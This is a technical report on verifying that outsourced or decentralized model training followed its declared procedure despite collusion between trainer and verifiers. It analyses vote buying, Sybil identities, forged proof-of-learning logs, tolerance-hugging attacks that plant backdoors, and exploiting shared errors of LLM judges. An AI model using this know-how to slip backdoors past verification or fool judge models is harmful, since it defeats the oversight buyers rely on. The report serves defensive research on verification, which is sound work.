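# Verifying AI training when the trainer and the verifiers may collude

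## What training verification checks, and how collusion defeats it

Training verification methods check whether a machine-learning model was produced by the training procedure its maker declared. Training requires expensive chips and skilled staff, so many organisations pay another firm to do it, and some networks split the work among strangers' machines. The buyer receives a large file of numbers and cannot tell from it how the seller produced them. Verification brings in other parties to repeat some of the work, score the result or check a mathematical proof of it. It fails if those parties collude with the seller to approve bad work.

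*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of an education company that hires a firm to adapt a language model to its teaching data. The firm might cut the training short to save money, slip in data that spreads misinformation, or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. Tests of the finished model miss some of these problems. An attack in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) changed a model's answers on chosen targets but left its overall benchmark scores almost unchanged.

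Papers use different names for the trainer and the verifiers. In this report, the trainer is the party that trains a model, or computes one contribution to it, and claims to have followed the declared procedure. A verifier is a party whose check or vote helps decide whether that claim is accepted. Several verifiers assigned to the same check form a panel. Collusion is an agreement, paid or unpaid, between the trainer and one or more verifiers to get bad work accepted.

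### Replaying a sample of the work

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training changes these numbers in small steps. At each step the trainer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error (the loss), and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the step as

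W_i = W_{i−1} − η · ∇L(W_{i−1})

where W stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and ∇L for the gradient, the slope of the average loss over the batch. An update is the change that one or more such steps produce. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in the run.

Anyone who has a checkpoint, the batches that came after it and the settings can replay the training, which means running the same steps and checking whether they lead to the next checkpoint. An update is bad if the declared data, code and starting parameters do not produce it, or if it breaks a rule the parties agreed on.

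Before training, the buyer publishes the starting model, the data, the order of the batches and the random seeds, so that there is only one declared training path. The trainer then trains, saves checkpoints at regular intervals, and publishes a commitment to all of them. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that no longer matches if the trainer later alters any checkpoint. The intervals that the verifiers will replay are drawn at random only after the trainer has published this commitment. In the scheme of Su and colleagues, the end of one interval is also the start of the next, the first checkpoint must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the buyer receives. The trainer therefore cannot submit honestly trained fragments from some other run.

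Replaying everything would cost about as much as the training did, so verifiers sample. If a share f of the intervals is bad and the draw picks q of them, the chance that it includes at least one bad interval is

1 − (1 − f)^q

If 5% of the intervals are bad and verifiers replay 50 at random, the chance of picking at least one bad interval is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This formula treats each pick as independent. If verifiers never pick the same interval twice, the chance is slightly higher, at about 93% for a run of 1,000 intervals.

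Sampling is much weaker against a trainer who needs only a little bad work. If one interval in 1,000 is bad, a verifier who checks 50 at random will miss it 95% of the time. The damage a single interval can do depends on its length and on how far the parameters are allowed to move within it.

### When cheating pays

Since a sample can miss, most designs add a penalty. The trainer posts a deposit S and loses it if a check finds bad work. Let G be the trainer's gain when bad work gets through, and p the chance of detection. Cheating pays on average when

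(1 − p)G > pS

At p = 0.92, a deposit deters cheating unless the gain is more than about twelve times the deposit. At p = 0.05, the case of the single bad interval, the deposit has to be nineteen times the gain to deter anyone.

Su and colleagues work out a fuller version that allows for honest trainers who fail the check by bad luck. Write η_fr for the chance of that, R for the trainer's fee, L for the penalty, C for the cost the cheat saves, and V for any private benefit from the bad model. Honesty is the better choice when

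(p − η_fr)(R + L) > C + (1 − p)V

If p falls to η_fr, cautiously set at 0.5%, the first bracket is zero and so is the whole left side. No penalty, however large, will then deter a trainer that saves anything by cheating.

Collusion lowers p, the probability of detection. Cheating is detected only if the draw hits a bad interval and the verifiers report what they found. If the trainer's accomplices control the verdict nine times in ten, p falls from 92% to about 9%, and the deposit needed to deter cheating rises from a twelfth of the gain to roughly ten times the gain. If they control it every time, p is zero and the first condition reduces to G > 0, so any gain makes cheating worthwhile. The trainer can also afford to share the proceeds with its accomplices, because it still profits if the bribes total less than G.

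A verifier offered a bribe makes the same calculation. It compares the bribe with its own deposit and future fees, multiplied by the chance that somebody checks its work. If nobody does, a small bribe should be enough to buy its vote. Even without bribes, p can fall because verifiers who never find cheating have little reason to keep paying for replays. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

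### Forms of collusion

The simplest form of collusion is buying votes. On a panel of five that decides by majority, the trainer needs three votes. If the system publishes each vote with the verifier's name, the trainer can promise to pay after the vote, once it has checked that the verifier voted as agreed.

A leak is easier to arrange, because one insider may be enough. If the trainer learns which 50 intervals the verifiers will replay, it can compute those honestly and fake the other 950. The run then passes even if every verifier works carefully and reports truthfully. Su and colleagues prevent this by using the trainer's commitment and a public random value to select the intervals. The random value appears only after the trainer commits, so there is no selection to leak beforehand. This shifts some trust to whoever produces the random value.

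A verifier who can see a colleague's vote may copy it and skip the replay to save the cost of the computation. Verifiers can do this without the trainer's involvement, but copying makes it much cheaper for the trainer to bribe the panel. If four members of a panel of five copy the fifth, the panel has done only one check, and the trainer needs to bribe only the fifth member.

One party may also control several members of the panel by registering accounts that look like separate participants, which researchers call Sybil identities. A single bribe to that party then buys several votes, and if the party is the trainer, no bribe is necessary. Selecting the panel at random offers limited protection, since a party with 40% of the accounts will hold 40% of the seats on average and sometimes a majority. Many networks weight votes by deposit so that splitting one deposit among ten accounts adds no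 voting power, but a wealthy participant can still buy influence openly with a larger deposit.

### Mistakes that verifiers share

A panel can also pass bad work without colluding if its members make the same mistakes. This matters most when verifiers use a language model to score an update instead of replaying it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect. They had language models choose the better of two answers, compared the choices with trusted labels, and calculated how far one judge's errors went together with another's. Their main group had ten judges: five small open models, each with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between errors was 0.21. The usual correction for such overlap is

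n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Ten judges come out as worth about 3.5 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that the figure describes lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they went wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, little better than a single judge, whereas three independent judges with the same accuracy would have reached about 98%. Picking judges from different companies did not help much. Across the frontier models tested, the errors of two models from different providers were about as correlated as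 those of two of Google's Gemini models.

The study is a preprint, and its judges compared answers rather than training updates, so the numbers may not carry over. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which is peer-reviewed, supports the direction of the result. It found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. A trainer can exploit these shared errors without talking to anyone, by testing bad updates on its own copy of a judge and submitting one that the judge accepts. Given these figures, much of the panel will probably accept it too.

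### Why honest replays disagree

Two parties who run the same training steps on different chips usually get different numbers, so they can disagree about the result of a replay.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65504, −65504 and 1 in a 16-bit format. Added from left to right, they total 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, their sum is −65503, which the format cannot hold, so it rounds to −65504 and the total is 0. A chip's hardware determines details such as this order. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on an L40S and 0.0020 on an A100.

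Srivastava and colleagues trace the differences between chip types to this rounding, to the way each type divides work among its parallel units, and to memory delays that change the order in which operations run. The discrepancies build up over many steps, so a verifier who insists on identical results will reject honest trainers. Most schemes therefore accept a replay that lands within some distance of the trainer's checkpoint.

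That tolerance gives a colluding verifier an excuse. Suppose it replays a bad interval, finds a mismatch and votes to accept. If challenged, it can say that its machine produced a smaller difference, or that the difference looked like drift. A second verifier with another chip will get a different number even if both are honest, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the first one lied. The excuse is less plausible when the mismatch is far outside the tolerance and several people repeat the check, but it is hard to refute near the boundary.

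A trainer can also exploit the tolerance by keeping each deviation just inside it. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), which describes a scheme that uses protected hardware to check work done on ordinary graphics chips, warns that these small deviations can add up without limit over a long run. It proposes counting every deviation found on a checked step against a fixed budget. Because the trainer does not know which steps the verifier will check, the sample puts a probable upper limit on the total deviation. The tolerance is also hard to set, because rare steps produce differences ten times larger than usual even when the trainer is honest, and a limit wide enough for those steps is too loose for the others. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate limit for each type of operation in the network, which also makes it possible to narrow a dispute to one operation.

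Other researchers try to eliminate the tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer compute at higher precision, round the results, and record which way it rounded in doubtful cases so that the auditor can round the same way. They got identical results on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of 23 million and 117 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Badash and colleagues exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, given only the type of chip. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Eigen Labs, describes a system for running finished models rather than training them. The system fixes the chip type and software in advance, so verifiers need only compare bytes. If an honest replay has only one possible result, a bribed verifier who accepts a different one is making a false statement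 that anybody with the right equipment can expose.

### Proof-of-learning and the forged proofs

Much of this field began with proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and batches, and the verifier replays the largest updates in each pass through the data, accepting those that land within a fixed distance of the logged checkpoint. Jia and colleagues expected that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model. They assumed an "honest and trusted verifier", which rules out collusion, but later attacks showed that a forger could fool even an honest verifier. Later that year, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, made up checkpoints and then slightly altered training examples until a replay appeared to lead from one checkpoint to the next. Fang, Jia and colleagues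 (2022), a team that included all the original authors, disputed how general that attack was in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, because it relied on widely spaced checkpoints and a verifier could stop it by asking for closer ones. They then produced two simpler forgeries. In the first, the forger draws a straight line from a random starting model to the stolen final model, places checkpoints along it, and reports a learning rate close to zero. Each move is small enough to fit within the tolerance, so the log passes even if the verifier replays every step. In the second, the forger performs a few large honest updates, which the verifier selects for checking, and fakes the rest. Fang and colleagues found that scaling the tolerance to the size of each update stopped all the known attacks, but they could not prove it would stop new ones, and they suggested commitments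 as a promising direction. Later designs addressed some of these weaknesses. Srivastava and colleagues removed the tolerance and added a dispute procedure, in which the trainer and auditor compare fingerprints to find the first step where they differ, a judge examines that step, and an auditor who raises a false alarm is penalized. Su and colleagues kept a tolerance, which they measured on ten types of chip, and selected the steps to check at random after the commitment.

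### What the designs assume

Every design needs some assumption about the participants or their tools to rule out collusion. These assumptions fall into five kinds.

The most common assumption is an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the panel, or of its voting weight, follows the rules. The vote is then correct even if the others collude. Su and colleagues make this assumption and treat attacks that corrupt a majority as out of scope. Some systems need a larger honest share. Alves and colleagues require honest participants to hold two thirds of the deposited money.

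Other designs need only one honest participant, provided that it repeats the work and that someone will hear its complaint. The trainer then has to bribe every participant, which is far harder than bribing three out of five. Alves and colleagues say that a single honest verifier is enough to detect fraud in their system, but a panel vote still settles the dispute, so a colluding panel could overrule that verifier. A design that relies on one honest participant therefore needs a referee, a person or program that can settle a small disputed step on the evidence.

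Verification that relies on self-interest does not need honest participants. It assumes they do what pays best, so the designer sets fees, deposits and rewards to make checking and reporting the most profitable choice. This can fail if a bad model is worth more to the trainer outside the scheme than the designer guessed, because the trainer can then pay verifiers more than the deposits they would lose.

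Cryptography or hardware can replace trust in the verifier. With a mathematical proof of correct computation, or a signed statement from a protected chip about the program it ran, bribing a verifier achieves little because anyone else can repeat the check. People must instead trust that the mathematics is sound or that the keys inside the chip stay secret. Srivastava and colleagues note that clients of protected hardware lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip.

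A verifier's interests can be opposed to the trainer's by choosing a rival that loses when the trainer cheats. Such a rival has a reason to check carefully and refuse bribes, even if it is not honest in general. But it may also have a reason to raise false alarms, and the assumption that their interests are opposed fails if the two make a deal that benefits them both at everyone else's expense.

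## A random panel repeats parts of the training (OVIG)

In OVIG, a scheme by Su and colleagues, each member of a panel replays a random sample of the training. The scheme covers jobs in which a customer hires a firm, the trainer, to adapt an open model to the customer's data. The panel has an odd number of members. Su and colleagues tested the replay check in detail but left the choice of panel members to other protocols.

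### From the public task to the payment

The customer first publishes the task, which specifies the starting model, the data, the training settings, which parameters may change, and how far a replay may differ from the trainer's result. The model and the data are too large to store on a blockchain, a public record that no single participant can rewrite, so only their fingerprints go there.

The trainer divides the run into intervals of a fixed length, called the stride. At the end of each interval, it saves the trainable parameters and any values that the training rule carries from one step to the next. After the last step, it publishes a commitment to the finished model and another to the whole sequence of saved states.

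The protocol selects intervals only after these commitments are made, using a seed computed from them and a later public random value, such as the hash of a new block. The trainer hands over the saved states at both ends of each selected interval. Each panel member checks these states against the commitment, replays the interval on its own machine and votes.

If a majority accepts every selected interval, the trainer receives its fee and gets its deposit back. If any interval fails, the trainer loses the fee and pays a penalty out of the deposit, which must at least cover the panel's cost.

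### Why the panel compares gradients

OVIG allows for differences between honest machines by comparing gradients, rather than by the simplest method, which is to limit the distance between the replayed parameters and the trainer's. The verifier computes the gradient on one batch of examples twice, once at the end state it reached itself and once at the end state the trainer committed to. It subtracts one gradient from the other, which gives one difference per trainable parameter, and sorts the differences by size.

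The verifier then compares the sorted differences with a boundary set at each of 23 percentiles. If the boundary at the 50th percentile were 0.001, for example, at least half the differences would have to be 0.001 or smaller. A similar boundary applies to relative differences. The interval fails if either set of differences exceeds its boundary at any of these percentiles.

To set the boundary, the customer or someone it appoints trains honestly for a short stretch before the job begins, for example five intervals, and repeats it on several types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training. For each parameter, they record the largest gradient difference on any of the chips. They turn these maxima into percentiles and multiply those by a safety factor, which was three in the attack tests.

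Su and colleagues prefer gradients partly because training rules often clip or rescale an update, which can shrink a deviation before it reaches the parameters. Gradients also reflect how much a change matters. If two sets of parameters differ by δW, their gradients differ by

H · δW

where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, averaged over the path between the two. Take two deviations of the same length r, one in a direction with curvature λ₁ and the other in a direction with curvature λ₂. A distance check cannot tell them apart. Their gradient differences have sizes r|λ₁| and r|λ₂|, so the one with more effect on the loss stands out.

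Percentiles keep information that a single distance loses. One difference of 10 and a hundred differences of 1 both give a Euclidean distance of 10, but their percentile profiles are very different.

The same formula shows that the check can miss some deviations. If the loss on the test batch is nearly flat in some direction, a deviation in that direction hardly changes the gradient. Su and colleagues accept this limit and claim to catch only "gradient-visible deviations". They also exclude attacks on the running values that the training rule stores.

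*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) compares parameters, with a tolerance that scales with how far they moved during the interval. The system also screens statistics from the whole run. It rejected between 0 and 4.4% of honest runs on models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. It relies on a single verifier, who is assumed to follow the procedure, and the paper leaves colluding verifiers to future work.

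### Tests of the boundary

Su and colleagues tested OVIG on four models: Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters; BERT-large, which sorted news articles by topic; ResNet-152, which classified images; and Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images. They calibrated on ten GPUs, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with 20 to 192 GB of memory each. In most tests, they trained and checked only a small part of the model, such as a component of about 25 million parameters in Qwen3-4B.

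Honest trainers rarely failed the check. With a boundary calibrated on the first 100 steps and no safety factor, at most 0.43% of the next 3,000 steps exceeded it. Su and colleagues then added the safety factor and applied boundaries to settings other than those they were calibrated on. The highest false rejection rate was 1.1%, when they used a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems for general instructions. Swapping boundaries among three GPUs caused no false rejections.

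The experiments also covered four ordinary deviations, in which the trainer skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an out-of-date gradient, computed at a lower precision than it had declared, or altered the input data. The trainer deviated in 200 of every 1,000 intervals. The check caught every interval with a deviation and rejected no honest one. When the panel checked single steps, these deviations typically exceeded the boundary by a factor of 700 or more.

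In a harder test, the trainer knew the boundary and stayed inside it while pushing the model towards chosen wrong answers. For each of three models, Su and colleagues picked the 100 cases closest to flipping, which favours the attacker. Without any check, the attack succeeded in 86% of cases on Qwen3-4B and in all cases on BERT-large and ResNet-152. It never succeeded when the trainer stayed inside the boundary. The attack lasted only 100 steps, though, and zero successes in 100 cases are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

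Differences between honest runs can grow larger over longer intervals, which could require a boundary so wide that it also accepts attacks. OVIG still rejected every attack at a stride of 2,000 steps. A check on parameter distance, modelled on proof-of-learning, accepted 11% of attacks on BERT-large and all attacks on the other two models.

All these results assume that an honest verifier opens the altered interval. No experiment included a panel member who lied about what it found.

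### What the checking costs

Su and colleagues modelled the computation needed for a run of one million steps, with five panel members and a stride of 2,000. This stride divides the run into 500 intervals, and the panel replays 25 of them (5%). Checking added 14.3% to the computation. This figure may be too low, because five members who each repeat 5% of the steps repeat 25% between them, and the paper does not explain the difference.

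Saving the trainer's state every 2,000 steps instead of at every step reduces the evidence it must keep from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. Su and colleagues estimate that the exactly reproducible training of Srivastava and colleagues would cost 4.75 times as much to verify in this setting and need over 1,100 times the storage.

A 5% sample will usually miss a single bad interval, so OVIG relies on the deposit to deter a trainer that tampers with only one. Su and colleagues put the required deposit at $493 for this run. Replaying 1% of the intervals instead of 5% would cut the added computation to about 3% but raise the deposit to $2,436.

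### The six assumptions

The paper lists six assumptions, which it labels A1 to A6.

| Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| A1: commitments are binding | The trainer cannot swap its saved states after publishing the fingerprints |
| A2: nobody can predict the selection | The trainer cannot do honest work only where the panel will look |
| A3: most panel members are honest | The verdict matches what the replay found |
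| A4: the boundary is honestly calibrated | The tolerance is no wider than honest hardware requires |
| A5: the trainer keeps its evidence and discloses it | The panel has something to replay |
| A6: participants maximise their expected payoff | Deposits and fees influence what they do |

The defence against collusion depends entirely on A3. If three of five panel members work for the trainer, they can vote to accept whatever they find, even though the commitments still bind, the selection is still random and the evidence is complete. The two honest members see the mismatch but lose the vote. The paper describes no way for them or an outsider to overturn the result with evidence.

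A4 also depends on A3, because the panel checks the calibration. A colluding majority at that stage could approve a boundary that is far too wide. Honest verifiers who later applied that boundary correctly would then unknowingly pass bad updates.

The payoff formulas in the paper cover only the trainer. They include no bribe, and no penalty for a panel member who votes wrongly or skips the replay. They therefore can't be used to show that taking a bribe would cost a verifier more than it earns, so A6, under which a rational verifier would refuse such a bribe, doesn't provide a second defence. Other designs try to fill this gap by paying verifiers according to what they find.

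*TAO* relies a little less on the vote. Once a dispute has been narrowed to a single operation, a referee can sometimes check the result against a mathematical limit on rounding error. In other cases a small committee votes, which again requires an honest majority.

### How often a random panel is corrupt

Su and colleagues point to existing methods for drawing a panel at random. How well a draw protects the vote depends on the panel's size and the share of colluders in the pool.

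Suppose that 30% of a large pool of verifiers collude with the trainer, and a fair draw picks five. The trainer controls the verdict if it has three, four or five of them. The chance of that is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.1631

or 16.3%. For a pool of limited size, the exact formula is

P = Σ C(M, m) · C(N − M, n − m) / C(N, n), summed over every m greater than n/2

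where N is the size of the pool, M the number of colluders, n the size of the panel, m the number of colluders on it, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VeriLLM*, use this formula for a network that checks the answers of finished models. With 30 colluders in a pool of 100, it gives 15.8% for a panel of five, so a small pool changes little here.

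A larger panel is more likely to resemble the pool. If 30% of the pool colludes, a panel of 21 has a corrupt majority 2.6% of the time. That looks safe for a single decision, but a network that builds a model from many trainers' contributions may draw a new panel for every update. Over 1,000 updates, about 26 panels would have a corrupt majority on average.

| Panel size | Corrupt majority, 30% collude | Expected corrupt panels in 1,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000 | Corrupt majority, 40% collude |
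|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.3% | 163 | almost 100% | 31.7% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 26 | almost 100% | 17.4% |
| 51 | 0.14% | 1.4 | 74% | 7.4% |
| 105 | 0.0009% | 0.009 | 0.9% | 1.9% |

If one accepted bad update is enough to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor that later training does not remove, the fourth column matters most. Keeping that figure below 1% takes a panel of 105. If overhead grows in proportion to panel size, the 14.3% that Su and colleagues report for five members becomes about 60% for 21 and 300% for 105. The last column shows the effect of assuming that 40% of the pool colludes rather than 30%. Even a panel of 105 is then corrupt in about one draw in fifty.

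The problem appears in *Biscotti* (2018), a design in which volunteers train a shared model and committees check their updates. *Biscotti* accepts a 1% chance of a corrupt majority in each committee, because its experiments last 100 rounds, and finds that 26 members are enough to meet that limit against an attacker with 30% of the voting weight. But over 100 rounds, a 1% risk per committee gives a 63% chance that at least one committee has a corrupt majority.

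Designers sometimes use a simpler formula for the chance of a corrupt majority. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025), which proposes paid juries for disputed online content, shows that this chance is at most exp[−2n(½ − p)²], where n is the panel size and p is the share of colluders in the pool. For a panel of 21 and p = 0.3, the formula gives 19%, far above the true 2.6%. It is a safe upper limit, but a designer who relied on it would choose a much larger panel than necessary.

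The table shows how often the trainer could get a bad update through. The risk to the trainer depends on when the panel is drawn. If it knows its panel before it trains, it can work honestly until it gets one that will approve a bad update, then cheat without risk. If the panel is drawn after the trainer's commitment, it has to commit to the bad update before it knows who will check it. Assuming the sample always includes the bad interval, the trainer then loses about five deposits per success with a panel of five, and about 37 with a panel of 21. The attack still pays if a single success is worth more than the lost deposits.

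### A draw that anyone can check

These odds also assume a fair draw. If an organiser picks the panel, outsiders can't calculate the risk of collusion. *Collusion-Resistant Worker Set Selection for Transparent and Verifiable Voting* (2022) makes this argument for voting systems and proposes a random draw that participants can check, which lets them calculate that risk.

The usual tool is a verifiable random function. The holder of a secret key feeds in a public input, and the function returns a number that looks random, along with a proof. Anyone with the matching public key can use the proof to check that the number is the only one that the secret key and input can produce, so the holder cannot draw again if it dislikes the result.

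In Wang and colleagues' system, the scheduler that assigns jobs generates verifiable randomness from a fingerprint of the customer's request and uses it to shuffle the list of registered machines. The first machine on the shuffled list does the work, and the next few check it. In their tests on ten machines, collusion succeeded 6.4 times as often without the verifiable randomness.

This draw can still be manipulated because the scheduler knows its own key. If it colludes with whoever sends the request, the two can privately try small variations of the request until one produces a friendly panel. With 30% colluders and a panel of five, that takes about six attempts on average. Drawing the panel the way OVIG selects intervals would prevent this, because that method mixes in a public value that appears only after the trainer has committed.

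The public value can come from several parties. In *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020), each party commits to a secret number and the draw uses the sum. The result is uniformly random if at least one party chose its number at random, even if all the others collude. If all the parties collude, they can choose the result, and the draw will still look fair to an auditor.

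*Blockene* (2020), a blockchain that runs on mobile phones, has each participant run the function on the hash of an earlier block, using its own key. Participants must register their keys at least 40 rounds before they can serve. Otherwise someone could wait for the hash and then generate new keys until one of them won a seat.

Verifiable randomness doesn't reduce the 16.3% chance of a colluding majority, but it stops anyone from secretly raising it. It does little against bribes offered after the draw. The 30% includes only verifiers who were already colluding, and a trainer that learns the five names and has time to approach them may need to persuade only one or two more. Private draws help because members can keep their seats secret until they vote. But a member who wants a bribe can use the random function's proof to show the trainer that it holds a seat.

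### A second panel

Checking every update with a large panel takes a lot of computation, so some designs start with a small panel and call a larger one only if somebody objects. Wang and colleagues allow one such repeat check. Their design requires an honest majority in the whole pool, but not in every small panel.

Whether the second panel protects against collusion depends on who may object to the first panel's verdict. In the main description of the protocol by Wang and colleagues, a rejected worker can ask for the second panel. This protects honest workers from a hostile panel, but not against a panel that colludes with the trainer, because a trainer whose bad update has passed will not object. The version they analyse mathematically also lets any verifier object, so one honest panel member can send a corrupt verdict to a new panel.

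With 30% colluders, a first panel of five and a second of 21, a bad update can now pass in two ways. All five members of the first panel are colluders 0.24% of the time, and then nobody objects. Otherwise, an honest member who lost the vote or the rejected trainer objects, and the update passes if the second panel has a majority of colluders, which happens 2.6% of the time. Overall, a bad update passes about 2.9% of the time, down from 16.3%. Most honest updates still need only five verifiers.

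Enlarging the second panel can lower the total only to 0.24%. Over 1,000 updates, that still leaves a 91% chance that at least one bad update could pass. Lowering the total further requires enlarging the first panel or giving outsiders the right to object.

Wang and colleagues give a formula for the size of the second panel. If 70% of the pool is honest and the verdict has to be right 99% of the time, the formula gives 58 members. This overestimates the size needed, since an exact calculation gives 31.

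OVIG also charges for appeals to deter dishonest workers. In the paper's example, a rejected worker loses 2 units if it accepts the verdict, loses 10 if it appeals and fails, and earns 6 if it appeals and wins. An appeal therefore pays only if the chance of winning is above one half. This assumes that the worker wants only its fee. If a bad update were worth about 290 units to the trainer, an appeal would pay even with a 2.6% chance of winning. Appeals can also hurt honest verifiers, because if a corrupt second panel overturns a correct rejection, the rules penalise the members of the first panel who voted to reject.

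### When one party holds many identities

Every figure so far depends on the colluders' share of the pool, which one party can raise by registering false accounts (Sybil identities). If 10 of 100 verifiers collude, a fair draw of five has a corrupt majority less than 1% of the time. If registration is free and the colluders add 200 false accounts, they hold 210 of 300 places, or 70%, and a panel of five has a corrupt majority about 84% of the time.

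Larger panels make this worse. A panel of 21 drawn from the same pool is corrupt more than 97% of the time, because a larger panel's makeup is closer to the pool's and the attacker now controls most of the pool. Verifiable randomness does not help, since the draw is already fair to each account. A second panel does not help either, since it comes from the same pool.

The calculation therefore depends on making it hard for one participant to get many places in the pool. *Biscotti* weights the draw by stake, the resources a participant has committed to the system, though an attacker can still buy stake. Barbosa and colleagues require every juror to have a verified identity, which prevents one person from holding several places, but a trainer could still bribe several jurors.

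## Paying verifiers to find planted checks (incentive-secure proof-of-learning)

OVIG's fees and deposits give the trainer a reason to be honest, but its payoff formulas leave out the panel members. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying verifiers to find markers that the trainer has hidden in its own run. The markers do not harm the model, and a verifier has to repeat some of the training to find them.

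Zhao and colleagues designed the scheme for a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by training models rather than by solving puzzles with no other use, as in Bitcoin. Their goal, which they call incentive security, is that a trainer who cheats to save computation earns less on average than one who trains honestly, even if the scheme misses some cheating.

### Why pass-or-fail reports are not enough

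The scheme starts from a theorem about the verifier's dilemma. If verifiers can report only "success" or "fail", and checking costs them something, then no system of payments can produce an equilibrium in which the trainer and all the verifiers are honest. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same.

To prove this, assume that such payments exist, and consider one verifier when everyone else is honest. The trainer's work is good, so an honest check always ends in "success". The verifier could send the same report without checking. Its payment depends only on the reports and on what the trainer did, and neither has changed, so it receives the same money and saves the cost of the check. It therefore gains by being lazy, which contradicts the assumption.

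A bigger bonus for catching cheats doesn't help, because in this equilibrium there are no cheats to catch. If a few trainers do cheat, a bonus helps only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues show that laziness pays best when the share of cheating trainers is below

M / (T(v₊ − v₀))

where M/T is the cost of replaying one stage of the run, v₊ the reward for finding a cheat and v₀ the ordinary reward for passing a run. If the bonus is worth 100 replays, verifiers stop checking once fewer than 1% of trainers cheat.

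Given the theorem, designers can either accept an equilibrium in which some trainers cheat and verifiers check some of the time, or ask verifiers for information they can give only by doing the work. Zhao and colleagues do the latter.

### From forced errors to flags

Planted errors are an older idea. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes TrueBit, a system for outsourcing large computations. In about one task in a thousand, TrueBit requires the party doing the computation to submit a wrong answer, and a verifier who challenges it wins a jackpot. Verifiers cannot predict which answers are wrong, so they have a reason to check them all. Because planted errors are so rare, the jackpot has to cover the cost of about a thousand checks. The paper estimates that customers would pay 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself to fund verification.

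Planting whole fake training runs would be awkward. If most of a fake run is bad, a verifier can spot it after one replay and stop checking. If only a little is bad, somebody has to do nearly all the work of a real run to produce a useless model. Planting a bad stage in the middle of a real run instead would spoil the stages after it.

Zhao and colleagues therefore plant "flags", which are stages that the trainer computes honestly but with a different random seed. Training usually shuffles the examples into an order set by the seed, so a different seed gives slightly different parameters but equally valid training.

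### Training and checking a run

The protocol calculates the seeds from the latest block on the chain and the trainer's identity. A trainer cannot submit a finished model it already has, whether its own or stolen, because that model was trained on the examples in a different order. Assigned seeds also leave only one correct result for each stage, so verifiers can require an exact match. This removes the tolerance that forged proofs exploited in the original proof-of-learning.

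The trainer divides the run into stages. Each stage has three permitted seeds, one normal and two for flags, called F₁ and F₂. The trainer secretly selects a fixed share of the stages, 20% in the experiments, and trains half of them with the F₁ seed and half with the F₂ seed. After training, it publishes a fingerprint of each stage's final parameters and a fingerprint of the list of flags.

Five verifiers then each publish a random number, and the numbers together determine which stages they all check. As in OVIG, each verifier receives the saved parameters for those stages and checks them against the fingerprints. It then replays each stage with the normal seed. If the result matches, it reports "normal". Otherwise it picks one of the two flag seeds at random and replays the stage again. If the new result matches, it reports that flag. If not, it reports the other flag without a third replay,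 on the assumption that cheating is rare.

The verifiers publish fingerprints of their reports before they reveal the reports, and the trainer reveals its flag list at the same time. A stage passes if at least three of the five reports agree with the list. The trainer gets its reward only if every checked stage passes.

The second type of flag keeps verifiers from guessing. If there were only one type, a verifier whose first replay failed could report "flag" without finding out whether the stage was valid. With two types, a guess is wrong half the time, and the penalty for a wrong report is twice the reward for a right one.

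Two details of the procedure need more work. An exact match may fail if the verifiers use different types of chip. Zhao and colleagues suggest high precision and a very small tolerance, but they ran their experiments on a single computer. The pseudocode also makes copying easy, because it computes each fingerprint from the reports alone. Honest verifiers of an honest run send identical reports and fingerprints, so a lazy verifier can republish another verifier's fingerprint and copy the report once that verifier reveals it. The usual remedy is to include the verifier's identity and a secret random number in each fingerprint.

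### What a verifier earns

A verifier receives a reward R₁ for each flag it reports correctly, nothing for a correct "normal", and a penalty of 2R₁ for any report that the vote rejects. When a fifth of the stages carry flags, the paper requires R₁ to be worth at least 11 replays. If R₁ is worth 12, an honest verifier earns an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 replays per stage. It spends 1.2, because a flagged stage takes two replays and any other stage takes one, so it keeps 1.2. A verifier that always reports "normal" without checking loses 24 on every flag, or an average of 4.8 per stage.

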